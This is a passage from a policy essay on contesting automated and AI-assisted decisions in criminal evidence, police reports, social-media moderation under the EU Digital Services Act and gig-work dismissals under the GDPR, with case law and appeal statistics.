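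*Pickett* and *Arteaga* come from an intermediate court in a single state, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them. But they suggest that the outcome depends less on the technology than on which side has to be specific first.

### Trade secrets and machines on the stand

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that criminal cases should have no trade-secret privilege, the obstacle that stopped Chubbs. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a company's ideas, and a public defender doesn't compete with the maker of a DNA program. If the company fears a leak, a judge can issue a protective order. Judges do this routinely in civil suits, where the person asking for the secret may well be a competitor. The test in *Chubbs* came from a civil case, *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), about a formula for tyre rubber.

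Wexler's proposal would only remove the extra hurdle that defendants can face when the code they request is commercially valuable. They would still have to show that the code was relevant, and a judge could still reject an oppressive request. Courts regularly make people reveal their medical histories and private messages at trial, and Wexler sees no good reason to give a company's secrets more protection.

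Vendors reply that one leak could ruin them and that they might stop selling to the police. A government could reduce the risk of losing vendors by making disclosure a condition of the contract, at least where it has more than one supplier to choose from. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, has a better objection. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and he has estimated that reading it carefully would take more than eight years. He thinks that testing the program on samples with known answers is much more informative. That is probably true for finding out how often the program is wrong in ordinary use, but such tests may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. The expert in the New York case found a fault by reading the code.

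Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, is concerned more with how a court should treat a machine's claims than with secrecy. Evidence law limits the use of statements that people make out of court, because the speaker may have lied, misremembered, misperceived or been unclear, and nobody can question them about it. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth argues that machines have their own failings, which can mislead a jury in similar ways. A programmer may have built in a false assumption, an operator may have entered the wrong data, or the output may be too ambiguous for a jury to interpret. In the New York murder case *People v. Hillary*, one program, STRmix, linked the defendant to a DNA sample and another, TrueAllele, did not, so at least one of them must have handled the sample badly.

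Nobody can cross-examine a program, so Roth proposes substitutes. The defence could be allowed to examine and test the machine before trial. Federal law already gives defendants a prosecution witness's earlier statements once the witness has testified, and Roth suggests similar access to a machine's earlier outputs, which would show whether they were inconsistent. Courts could hear from the people who designed or ran the machine, and could require corroboration of some kinds of machine evidence before convicting. Earlier outputs could also help a driver or an Instagram user. If Meta's monitor had passed an identical photograph the week before, Lucia would have had a strong argument.

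Not all of these substitutes require source code, so Roth's approach is more practical than demanding everything. But someone must have kept the outputs, and a court must order access to them.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges have spent three years considering a rule that would do part of what Roth wants. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, anyone who calls an expert must first satisfy the judge that the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, and reliably applies reliable methods. A party can avoid this requirement by presenting a computer's conclusion without an expert. Furman explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a starker example from Jeffrey Bellin, a Vanderbilt law professor, who writes that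 no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft Rule 707 for comment. The Department of Justice dissented, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft's first sentence said a court could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met Rule 702's requirements, in cases where Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. The second sentence exempted "simple scientific instruments".

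Prosecutors who wanted to present a facial recognition match through the officer who ran the search would therefore have had to prove that the system was reliable, including for the kind of image they had used. They would not have had to give the defence anything in advance, because an admissibility rule governs what the jury may hear and leaves what the other side may see, and when, to disclosure rules. Robert Friedman of the law firm King & Spalding made this point in testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing on Proposed Amendments* (2026), and predicted that only some judges would demand early disclosure of a model's identity, settings and error rates. Parties in civil cases could request logs and validation records through ordinary discovery, but the resulting disputes over trade secrets might last until the trial.

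Rule 707 would not have helped any of the four defendants, even if their states had copied it. The rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing, which is when Loomis's score was used. In *Chubbs* and *Pickett* the prosecution had an expert to present TrueAllele, so the usual test for experts applied. Arteaga's prosecutors could leave the software out of the trial and call the two witnesses instead. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty in any case, so no judge rules on most of the evidence against them.

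An admissibility rule can still put pressure on a vendor to explain its program. If the vendor refuses, the judge may find that the prosecution hasn't proved the program reliable and exclude its output. The trial judge in *Chubbs* tried this. The pressure works only when the prosecution needs that output at trial.

The committee heard considerable opposition in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that all five witnesses at the first hearing came to comment on the draft, and that lawyers there were sceptical. Critics thought "machine-generated" could include almost anything, and a column in Above the Law pointed out that the term would cover a calculator. At the second hearing, William Carlucci of Barnes & Thornburg argued that nobody could assess how reliably an AI tool had been applied without examining its maker's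 trade secrets. Mark Abramowitz, who broadly supported the rule, asked whether all the source code would have to be turned over, and whether OpenAI would face discovery whenever another company's product ran on ChatGPT. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence by giving parties a way to avoid using experts.

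In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Department of Justice predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing this kind of evidence. She wanted expert-style scrutiny of software that infers who a phone's owner associates with, but not of software that only copies the phone's contents. The shortage of reported cases is weak support for the government's view, because a defendant who never learns of a facial recognition search can't object to it and create a precedent. Arteaga could object because he knew about the search in his case.

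By the deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. At its meeting on 7 May, the committee settled on a better draft. It covered "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, ordinarily required an expert to explain the system, and admitted the evidence only if the other side had received reasonable notice. This draft would probably not have covered Horizon, which added up transactions and did not make predictions.

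The notes to this draft came closer to full disclosure than the rule itself. They suggested that a judge consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opponent has access to the system and has received the sort of information a human expert would have to provide. But these were factors in deciding whether to admit the evidence. For duties before trial, the notes referred the parties to the existing rules of civil and criminal procedure, which left the gaps in Rule 16 in place.

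The committee decided not to publish the new draft and to consult technologists and litigators first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) listed the next meeting for 15 October in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the symposium planned for that month as a chance to decide whether the rule and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary. No rule has been adopted so far. In the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

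Bellin instead proposes extending the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, and under his proposal they also couldn't repeat what a chatbot told them unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit, since its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin's version would deal well with the officer and ChatGPT, but it is still a rule about admissibility and would have helped Arteaga no more than Rule 707.

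### When nobody kept a record

All of these proposals assume that there is a record to disclose. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court entered the same prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time, according to papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for its May meeting. His opponents couldn't have obtained the original exchange from him under any disclosure rule, because he hadn't kept it.

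Police reports now raise the same problem. The body camera maker Axon sells a program called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the program did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

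A defendant will often have the camera footage, but she also needs the AI's draft of the police report, mainly because officers report things the camera missed and may testify about them months later. Suppose a report says that the suspect reached for his waistband. If that sentence was in the AI's draft, the officer may have accepted a guess by the software. If the officer added it himself, he either saw it happen or made it up. The signed report looks the same in either case. Some errors are easy to catch. Police in Heber City, Utah, got a draft that said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. A mistake about who shouted first would be much harder to spot.

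California addressed this with Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026. A report that an officer wrote with AI must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that he has checked it. Utah had passed a law in 2025 that required a disclaimer and the officer's certification. California's law also requires the police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and which video and audio went into it. A lawyer could compare the draft with the final report to see what the officer changed. If he changed nothing in a long and complicated report, she could ask him how carefully he had read it.

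The California law requires the police to keep the record, but it doesn't give the accused a new right to see it. She has to ask for the draft under the ordinary rules of discovery, including *Brady*. The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. This is fair to officers, who shouldn't have to answer for words they didn't write. But it may also give prosecutors an argument for withholding drafts, since California's discovery statute requires them to hand over their witnesses' statements.

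## The case for reasons and outside review, from content moderation

Disclosure in a criminal case requires a prosecutor to assemble the file, and a defence team can spend weeks reading it. Social media companies make millions of moderation decisions a day. Meta alone disables billions of accounts every year, according to McConnell's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

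Many people who work on content moderation therefore favour a quicker procedure. The platform sends the user a short statement of its reasons. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the platform for free, and if that fails, to an independent reviewer. The reviewer asks the platform for the evidence, some of which the user may never see, and decides whether the platform followed its own rules.

Outside review suits disputes in which the user already has the evidence and lacks only a fair judge. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer of artistic nudes who complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed a picture. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, looked at the picture, disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta restored it in March.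 Meta's internal file would hardly have helped the photographer, who knew what was in the picture and could read the rule.

An outside reviewer can also notice things that no single user could. A body that heard complaints from dozens of sub-postmasters could have spotted the pattern in Horizon's shortfalls. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) makes a similar argument about social media. Hughes runs the Appeals Centre, so he has an interest in the matter, but he can point to real patterns in its cases. The Centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech.

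Fake accounts make it hard to give every banned user a human review. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues from the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, point out that human review is expensive, while one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second. They would ideally require human review before any permanent ban on an established account with a person behind it, and let platforms ban fake accounts in bulk. But a platform must first decide which accounts are fake, and it usually leaves that to software. A real person whom the software mistook for a bot would lose the human review that could have corrected the mistake.

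### Three articles of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, puts this procedure into law. Article 17 requires a platform to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes her post, cuts off her payments or suspends her account because of something she posted. The statement must name the rule, explain why the content breaks it and set out the facts the platform relied on. It must also disclose whether software found the content or helped make the decision, and list the ways to challenge the decision. If somebody reported the user, the platform may name that person only when strictly necessary. The article exempts high-volume deceptive commercial content, so platforms don't have to tell spammers how they were caught.

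The reasons must be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, and must let the user pursue her remedies effectively. Meta's notice to Camille Hanson looks inadequate by that test because it didn't identify a post. The DSA protects her because she runs her business from Portugal. But Article 17 requires a description of the facts, not the record itself, so a platform can comply without sending a copy of the post, the monitor's score or a reviewer's notes.

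Article 20 covers the appeal inside the company. For at least six months after a decision, the user can complain electronically and free of charge, as can a person who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform has to handle complaints promptly and without arbitrariness, reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and send a reasoned reply that mentions the outside bodies. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform can't make them solely by automated means. Article 20 doesn't give the user a right to see anything new before she argues her case.

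Under Article 21, she can then take the dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. She pays a nominal fee at most. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's guidance, *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Both sides must engage with it in good faith, but a platform may refuse to engage if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved, according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

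The article has two weaknesses that proved important. It doesn't list the evidence that a platform must send the reviewer, so the reviewer has to rely on the general duty of good faith. The reviewer's decision also doesn't bind the platform. The European Commission, which drafted the law, had proposed binding decisions, but national governments in the Council of the EU got them removed during the negotiations.

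### Fifty million reversals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These figures are the best evidence for this position. The platforms handled the appeals without having to prepare an evidence file for any of the users, and a procedure that required full disclosure would probably have reached only a small fraction of them.

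Like Australian Catholic University's dismissal rate, though, the 30% isn't an error rate, because some innocent people will have lost their appeals and some guilty people will have won. People who appeal are more likely than others to think they did nothing wrong, so platforms may have made fewer mistakes in the decisions that nobody appealed. The total also counts a restored comment and a restored business account as one reversal each, so a platform could do well on comments and terribly on accounts without much effect on the overall figure.

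Nearly all of these disputes are about platforms' own rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, and only 1% because someone had reported content as illegal. An outside reviewer therefore mostly checks whether a company applied its own policy correctly. To do that, she usually needs to see the post as well as the policy.

Very few users reach an outside reviewer. In the same six months, the out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, while internal appeals across all platforms averaged more than 40 million per half-year. The out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases.

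### What happened when reviewers asked for the evidence

The Appeals Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision in the user's favour.

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made some 10,200 decisions, each taking 65 days on average. After reviewing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378, or 72%, were default decisions.

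Results varied greatly by type of dispute. The Centre doesn't give a figure for default decisions on accounts, but subtracting the other types from the total leaves about 5,000.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided on the content | Default decisions | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post left online | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | About 1,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | About 1,200 | 52% |
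| Account suspended | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | About 5,000 | 35% |

Overall, the Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. Most of those cases were about posts that platforms had left online, where the complainant is the accuser. When a platform had punished the complainant by removing a post or suspending an account, the Centre disagreed about half the time.

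The biggest failure was in reviewing account suspensions. Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, and more than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre decided fewer than 150 based on the content. Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

When the Centre did receive the content, the procedure worked much as its supporters hope. The Centre agreed with TikTok's suspension of a Dutch user whose post praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. It disagreed with the suspension of a Romanian user for hate speech, because the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike, so that the mistake wouldn't count towards another ban, and TikTok did both.

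The Centre was much better at deciding disputes about posts left online, probably in part because it didn't always need the platform's help. The complainant can send a link to the post, which the Centre can use if the platform sends nothing. A banned user often doesn't know which post to send, and even if she does, the platform may have deleted it. If platforms had to give her a copy of the post along with their reasons, she could pass it on to the reviewer. She might send the wrong post, or a harmless one, but then the platform would have a motive to produce the right one.

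### Winning by default

A user who wins by default may get nothing except a letter. The Centre sends its decision to her and to the platform, and the platform can ignore it. The Centre doesn't know how often this happens, because platforms don't consistently report what they did. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The Centre had seen the posts in those disputes. A platform has even less reason to act on a default decision, because the Centre can't explain what the platform got wrong.

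It can't explain this because the Centre doesn't know whether the platform got anything wrong. If the 35% rate for accounts also held for the roughly 5,000 default decisions, about 1,750 of those users would have deserved their accounts back and 3,250 would not, yet all of them would have received the same decision. The true share could be higher or lower, since platforms may be more willing to send the evidence when it supports them, or may simply send it when they can find it. Someone could add the default decisions to the reviewed ones and claim that platforms lose 88% of the time, but this would be as misleading as inferring from a low reversal rate that a monitor is accurate.

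When employers produced no weekly wage records, Michigan's unemployment agency ruled against them and reversed its fraud findings against the accused, which it could do because the decisions were its own. The Appeals Centre can't reverse Meta's decisions. Giving it that power would encourage platforms to find the evidence, but it would also put some dangerous accounts back online when platforms missed the deadline. A fine for failing to produce the evidence would avoid this. A platform that loses already has to pay the reviewer's fee, but the fee can't exceed the reviewer's costs, according to *Out-of-court dispute resolution bodies*, guidance from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, so it does little to deter a company of Meta's size.

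Platforms sometimes tell the Centre that they can't find the content, even though the user has supplied all the details that the platforms and the Centre agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send something of little use instead, such as the short biography on the user's profile. Some have also justified sending nothing by arguing that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The Centre disagrees, and the official text from the Council of the European Union counts suspending an account as content moderation.

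The platforms' difficulty may be partly real. The Centre asks for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but most of the users in its eligible cases had lost their accounts under the platforms' account policies. A ban for running a fake account may rest on login records and links to other accounts, and there may be no post to send. The last post is also not enough to judge a ban based on a tally of strikes. If the second of a user's five strikes was a mistake, the Centre could review the fifth, agree with it and miss the error. The Centre needs a better definition of what platforms must hand over for each kind of ban. Platforms, regulators, the Commission and the out-of-court bodies are negotiating best-practice recommendations that could supply one.

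YouTube at first sent the Centre nothing. By August 2025 the Centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube and the Centre then finalised a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first pieces of content, though it still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments. It is reasonable for such an agreement to address privacy, because a suspended account may contain messages and photographs from other people who haven't asked an outside body to look at them. But privacy is a much weaker objection to sharing a single post that the user published herself and now wants a reviewer to see.

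Hughes defends non-binding decisions by arguing that they expose recurring faults and push platforms to think again. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and it lists carrying out these decisions as one way to do so. This is a good argument for the roughly 2,900 decisions the Centre made after looking at the content. The only recurring fault the default decisions can expose is that platforms don't send the evidence.

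### Automated bans and automated appeals

Hanson and Lucia, the Texan whom Instagram suspended over child exploitation rules, are among the many people who have complained about Meta throughout 2025 and 2026. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, The Next Web reports. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, has documented over 700 reports across Europe this year, according to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

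These numbers come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how many bans are wrongful. But if Meta disabled two billion accounts in a year and only one ban in 100,000 was a mistake, 20,000 people would still lose their accounts by mistake.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. Some months later it laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done this work. Its spokesman said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If both figures are right, replacing human moderators improves the first decision, but it doesn't follow that AI should also decide the appeal.

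An appeal corrects errors only if the second decision can differ from the first, which requires a different judge or new information. Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 people, and other humans who hear the appeals reverse 60% of those bans, leaving 400 people wrongly banned. An AI system that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly ban 870. If the same system then hears the appeals and looks at the same posts, it will probably repeat nearly all its mistakes, leaving about twice as many people wrongly banned as under human review. This result depends on the 60%, which is an invented figure. Tired human reviewers who uphold every ban would be no better than the AI system reviewing itself.

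Users have reason to suspect that Meta's appeals often have neither. Meta took a week to reject Hanson's appeal, but many people told the Oversight Board that Meta had rejected theirs within moments, which is hardly enough time for a person to read them. If software alone made those decisions, and the users were in the EU, Meta broke Article 20. An outsider can't tell whether it did, because Meta also holds the records of who or what decided each appeal.

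Meta told Hanson that its decision was final, but the DSA entitled her to take the dispute to an out-of-court body, and by then the Appeals Centre accepted disputes about fraud. Based on the Centre's figures, she would most likely have won by default but remained banned.

Some users can't get even that from the Centre, which doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything of the kind, and others said that strangers had taken over their accounts. A European in either position would have to find another certified body that accepts such cases, or go to court. Innocent people accused of child exploitation have a particularly strong need for independent review, because it is the worst thing Meta can accuse a user of, though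 there are good reasons not to send abuse images to a private organisation in Dublin.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

In June 2026, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on a disabled account, in the case of the man who posted a bullseye over a journalist's face. It upheld the ban but criticized almost everything about how Meta had reached it. Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat. The journalist had to complain twice through people she knew at the company, and a woman without such contacts would have had no recourse.

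The Board thought the delay had been unfair to the account holder too, because earlier action might have given him more chances to understand what he was doing wrong and stop. Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that and a permanent ban. He also could not easily have worked out the rules, because Meta listed a 30-day block on creating content after five strikes on one page and after ten on another.

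One advantage of outside review in this case was that the Oversight Board could weigh evidence that nobody would have wanted to give the man. Meta answered all the Board's questions, and the journalist gave the Board a statement alleging that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. To protect her, the Board left some details out of its published decision.

But the Board received no statement from the account holder, because Meta had referred the case and there was no appeal. This probably made no difference, because the two posts were clear threats and he had over 70,000 followers who might act on them. It could matter a lot in a closer case, because an outside reviewer can miss an innocent explanation as easily as an honest prosecutor can. Meta also chose which case to refer, so it is not surprising that it was in the right.

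The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from banned users who didn't understand the reason for their ban or thought it was wrong. It responded by recommending good practices for the whole industry. Platforms should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal, and should disclose whether automation or a government request played a part. Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and should have a dashboard of their past violations that they can download and still open after a permanent ban. The Board accepts that AI can help with appeals, but it wants human review for borderline cases and considers it pointless to run the same decision through the same automated process again.

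These are guiding principles rather than formal recommendations because Meta had referred the case as a pilot. They also come closer to providing access to evidence than they appear to. The dashboard would have shown Hanson what she was defending if it linked each violation to the post behind it, though a list of the rules alone would have told her nothing new.

### Three attachments

In October 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their disagreement or submit evidence when they appealed a decision (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). For example, someone whose page Meta had taken down couldn't attach a document to prove that the page was hers. The Commission could have fined Meta up to 6% of its worldwide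 annual turnover if it had confirmed the finding.

Meta offered to change its system instead. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made the company's promises legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files.

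This should help people who know what they are accused of. A hacked user could attach a police report, and Lucia could have attached proof of her friend's age if she had been in Europe and had known that the photograph was the problem. Attachments would also give an automated appeal new information. But users would send evidence to Meta without receiving any from it. Hanson would have had to choose three files to defend everything on two accounts.

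Ströbele Romero reports that Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the attachments and what part automation will play. Dimitratou also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting unlawful bans. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. The Commission currently has no proceedings open on Meta's content moderation or its handling of complaints.

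The European Commission is also pressing Meta to catch more wrongdoers. On 3 December, three days after accepting the promises about appeals, it published another preliminary finding, that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for not adopting measures to detect the fake accounts behind many of these advertisements. Meta may well respond by flagging more accounts for fraud, which is what it accused Hanson of. Unless the new detection is very precise, it will also flag more innocent people, who will then need the text box.

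## The case for data rights and representatives, from employment law

Like Camille Hanson, drivers and couriers who work through an app can lose their income the moment a company suspends their account. Disputing a suspension is risky because, even if they get the account back, they still depend on the same company for work. Few can afford a lawyer or make sense of a file of GPS coordinates.

Many trade unionists and data protection lawyers therefore want workers to have the right to obtain the data that a company holds about them. They also want unions or other representatives to have the right to collect that data, compare many cases and bring disputes on the workers' behalf.

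Suppose an app suspends 40 drivers for taking needless detours. Each driver's file shows that he left the recommended route, and after a few weeks he may not remember why. A union might notice that 31 of the drivers had turned off at the same junction, where roadworks had closed the street, but only if it could compare their routes.

A group may also be able to detect a rule that an individual can't. Italian unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over the software that decided which riders could book shifts first. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalised riders for missing work even when they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A single rider who got worse shifts after a strike would have struggled to rule out bad luck.

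### Two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about her and get a copy. The organisation must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it and where it got the data if not from her. She doesn't have to give a reason for asking. The EU Court of Justice held in *FT v DW* (2023) that a patient could have a free copy of dental records even if the purpose was to sue the dentist.

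The organisation has a month to reply, or up to three for a complex request. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can't just refer people to a download page on its website, because they can formally request kinds of data that the page leaves out.

A driver accused of fraud could use Article 15 to get the trip records, the ratings and the notes of a complaint. He couldn't use it to get the monitor's error rate or other drivers' files, because those aren't data about him.

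Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. When software alone makes the decision, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

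These two articles fit together poorly because a company that puts a competent manager in charge of dismissals falls outside Article 22, and may then not have to explain how its software works. Most workers would prefer to have a manager decide, but they would also like to know what information he got from the software.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber dismissed four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon for "fraudulent activity", which they denied. Their union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), alleged that Uber had never shown them the evidence or let them appeal, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported the case and related ones about pay and about Uber's rival Ola.

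The drivers did badly at first. According to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*, the district court accepted in 2021 that people had taken part in the dismissals, and it wanted more specific requests for data. But the court did order Uber to share the data it had used to suspend two drivers. Like Martell Chubbs when he requested source code, the drivers had to be specific about records they had never seen.

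But the court rejected Uber's argument that drivers who requested their data as a group were abusing data protection law, and it confirmed that unions could set up a trust to hold workers' data, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. A union could hardly have compared 40 files without that ruling.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, largely in the drivers' favour. In the dismissal case, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to flag suspected fraud, and that two members of its risk team then had to look at other facts before confirming it. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber didn't show how these employees had influenced the decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or heard their side. Fountain Court, a London barristers'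 chambers, quotes the court as calling the reviews little more than a "purely symbolic act". The court therefore found that Uber had broken Article 22.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had told this driver what the alleged fraud was and held an interview before the deactivation, so the court accepted that a human had been involved. A company can pass this test fairly easily, since the interviewer may believe the software and never look at the GPS trace. But the interview gave the driver a chance to explain, which the other three never had.

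Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people get around them. The court replied that the GDPR's exception for such interests limits only the right to a copy of the data, not the right to learn about automated decisions. In any case, Uber hadn't argued that it needed to withhold everything. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the court told Uber to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and how much weight each had "at an aggregate level", which is more than Eric Loomis ever learned about his COMPAS score.

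In the second case, drivers wanted data about their ratings and about the systems that matched them with passengers and set fares. Uber had sent a general description in a PDF. The court gave Uber a month to provide proper access, and held that a PDF was not a "structured, common, and machine-readable form", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* translates the legal test. The format matters because a union can't easily put the contents of 40 PDFs on one map.

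The third case was against Ola, which kept a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver. WageIndicator reports that Ola had wrongly refused to explain them. The court wanted an explanation complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

Uber still didn't explain the dismissals, although the drivers had won the right to know how it had judged them. In October 2023, after three years of litigation, the district court found that Uber had given two of the drivers further details only about the human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, and had told them nothing about the profiling. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. By then it owed the two drivers €584,000, with another €4,000 for every further day, as Eurofound's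 *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also records.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU Court of Justice has since ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the assessment worked.

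The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply by sending a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different data. This comes close to letting people test the system, but the company would choose which changes to try.

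The word "actually" may be the most useful part of the ruling for workers. The Austrian court that referred the case had noticed that the information given to the customer indicated good creditworthiness, the opposite of the assessment. A worker with both the explanation and a copy of her data has some chance of noticing such a mismatch.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. The company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An authority could, for example, let Uber hide the number of detours that triggers a suspension but require it to list the detours it had counted against the driver.

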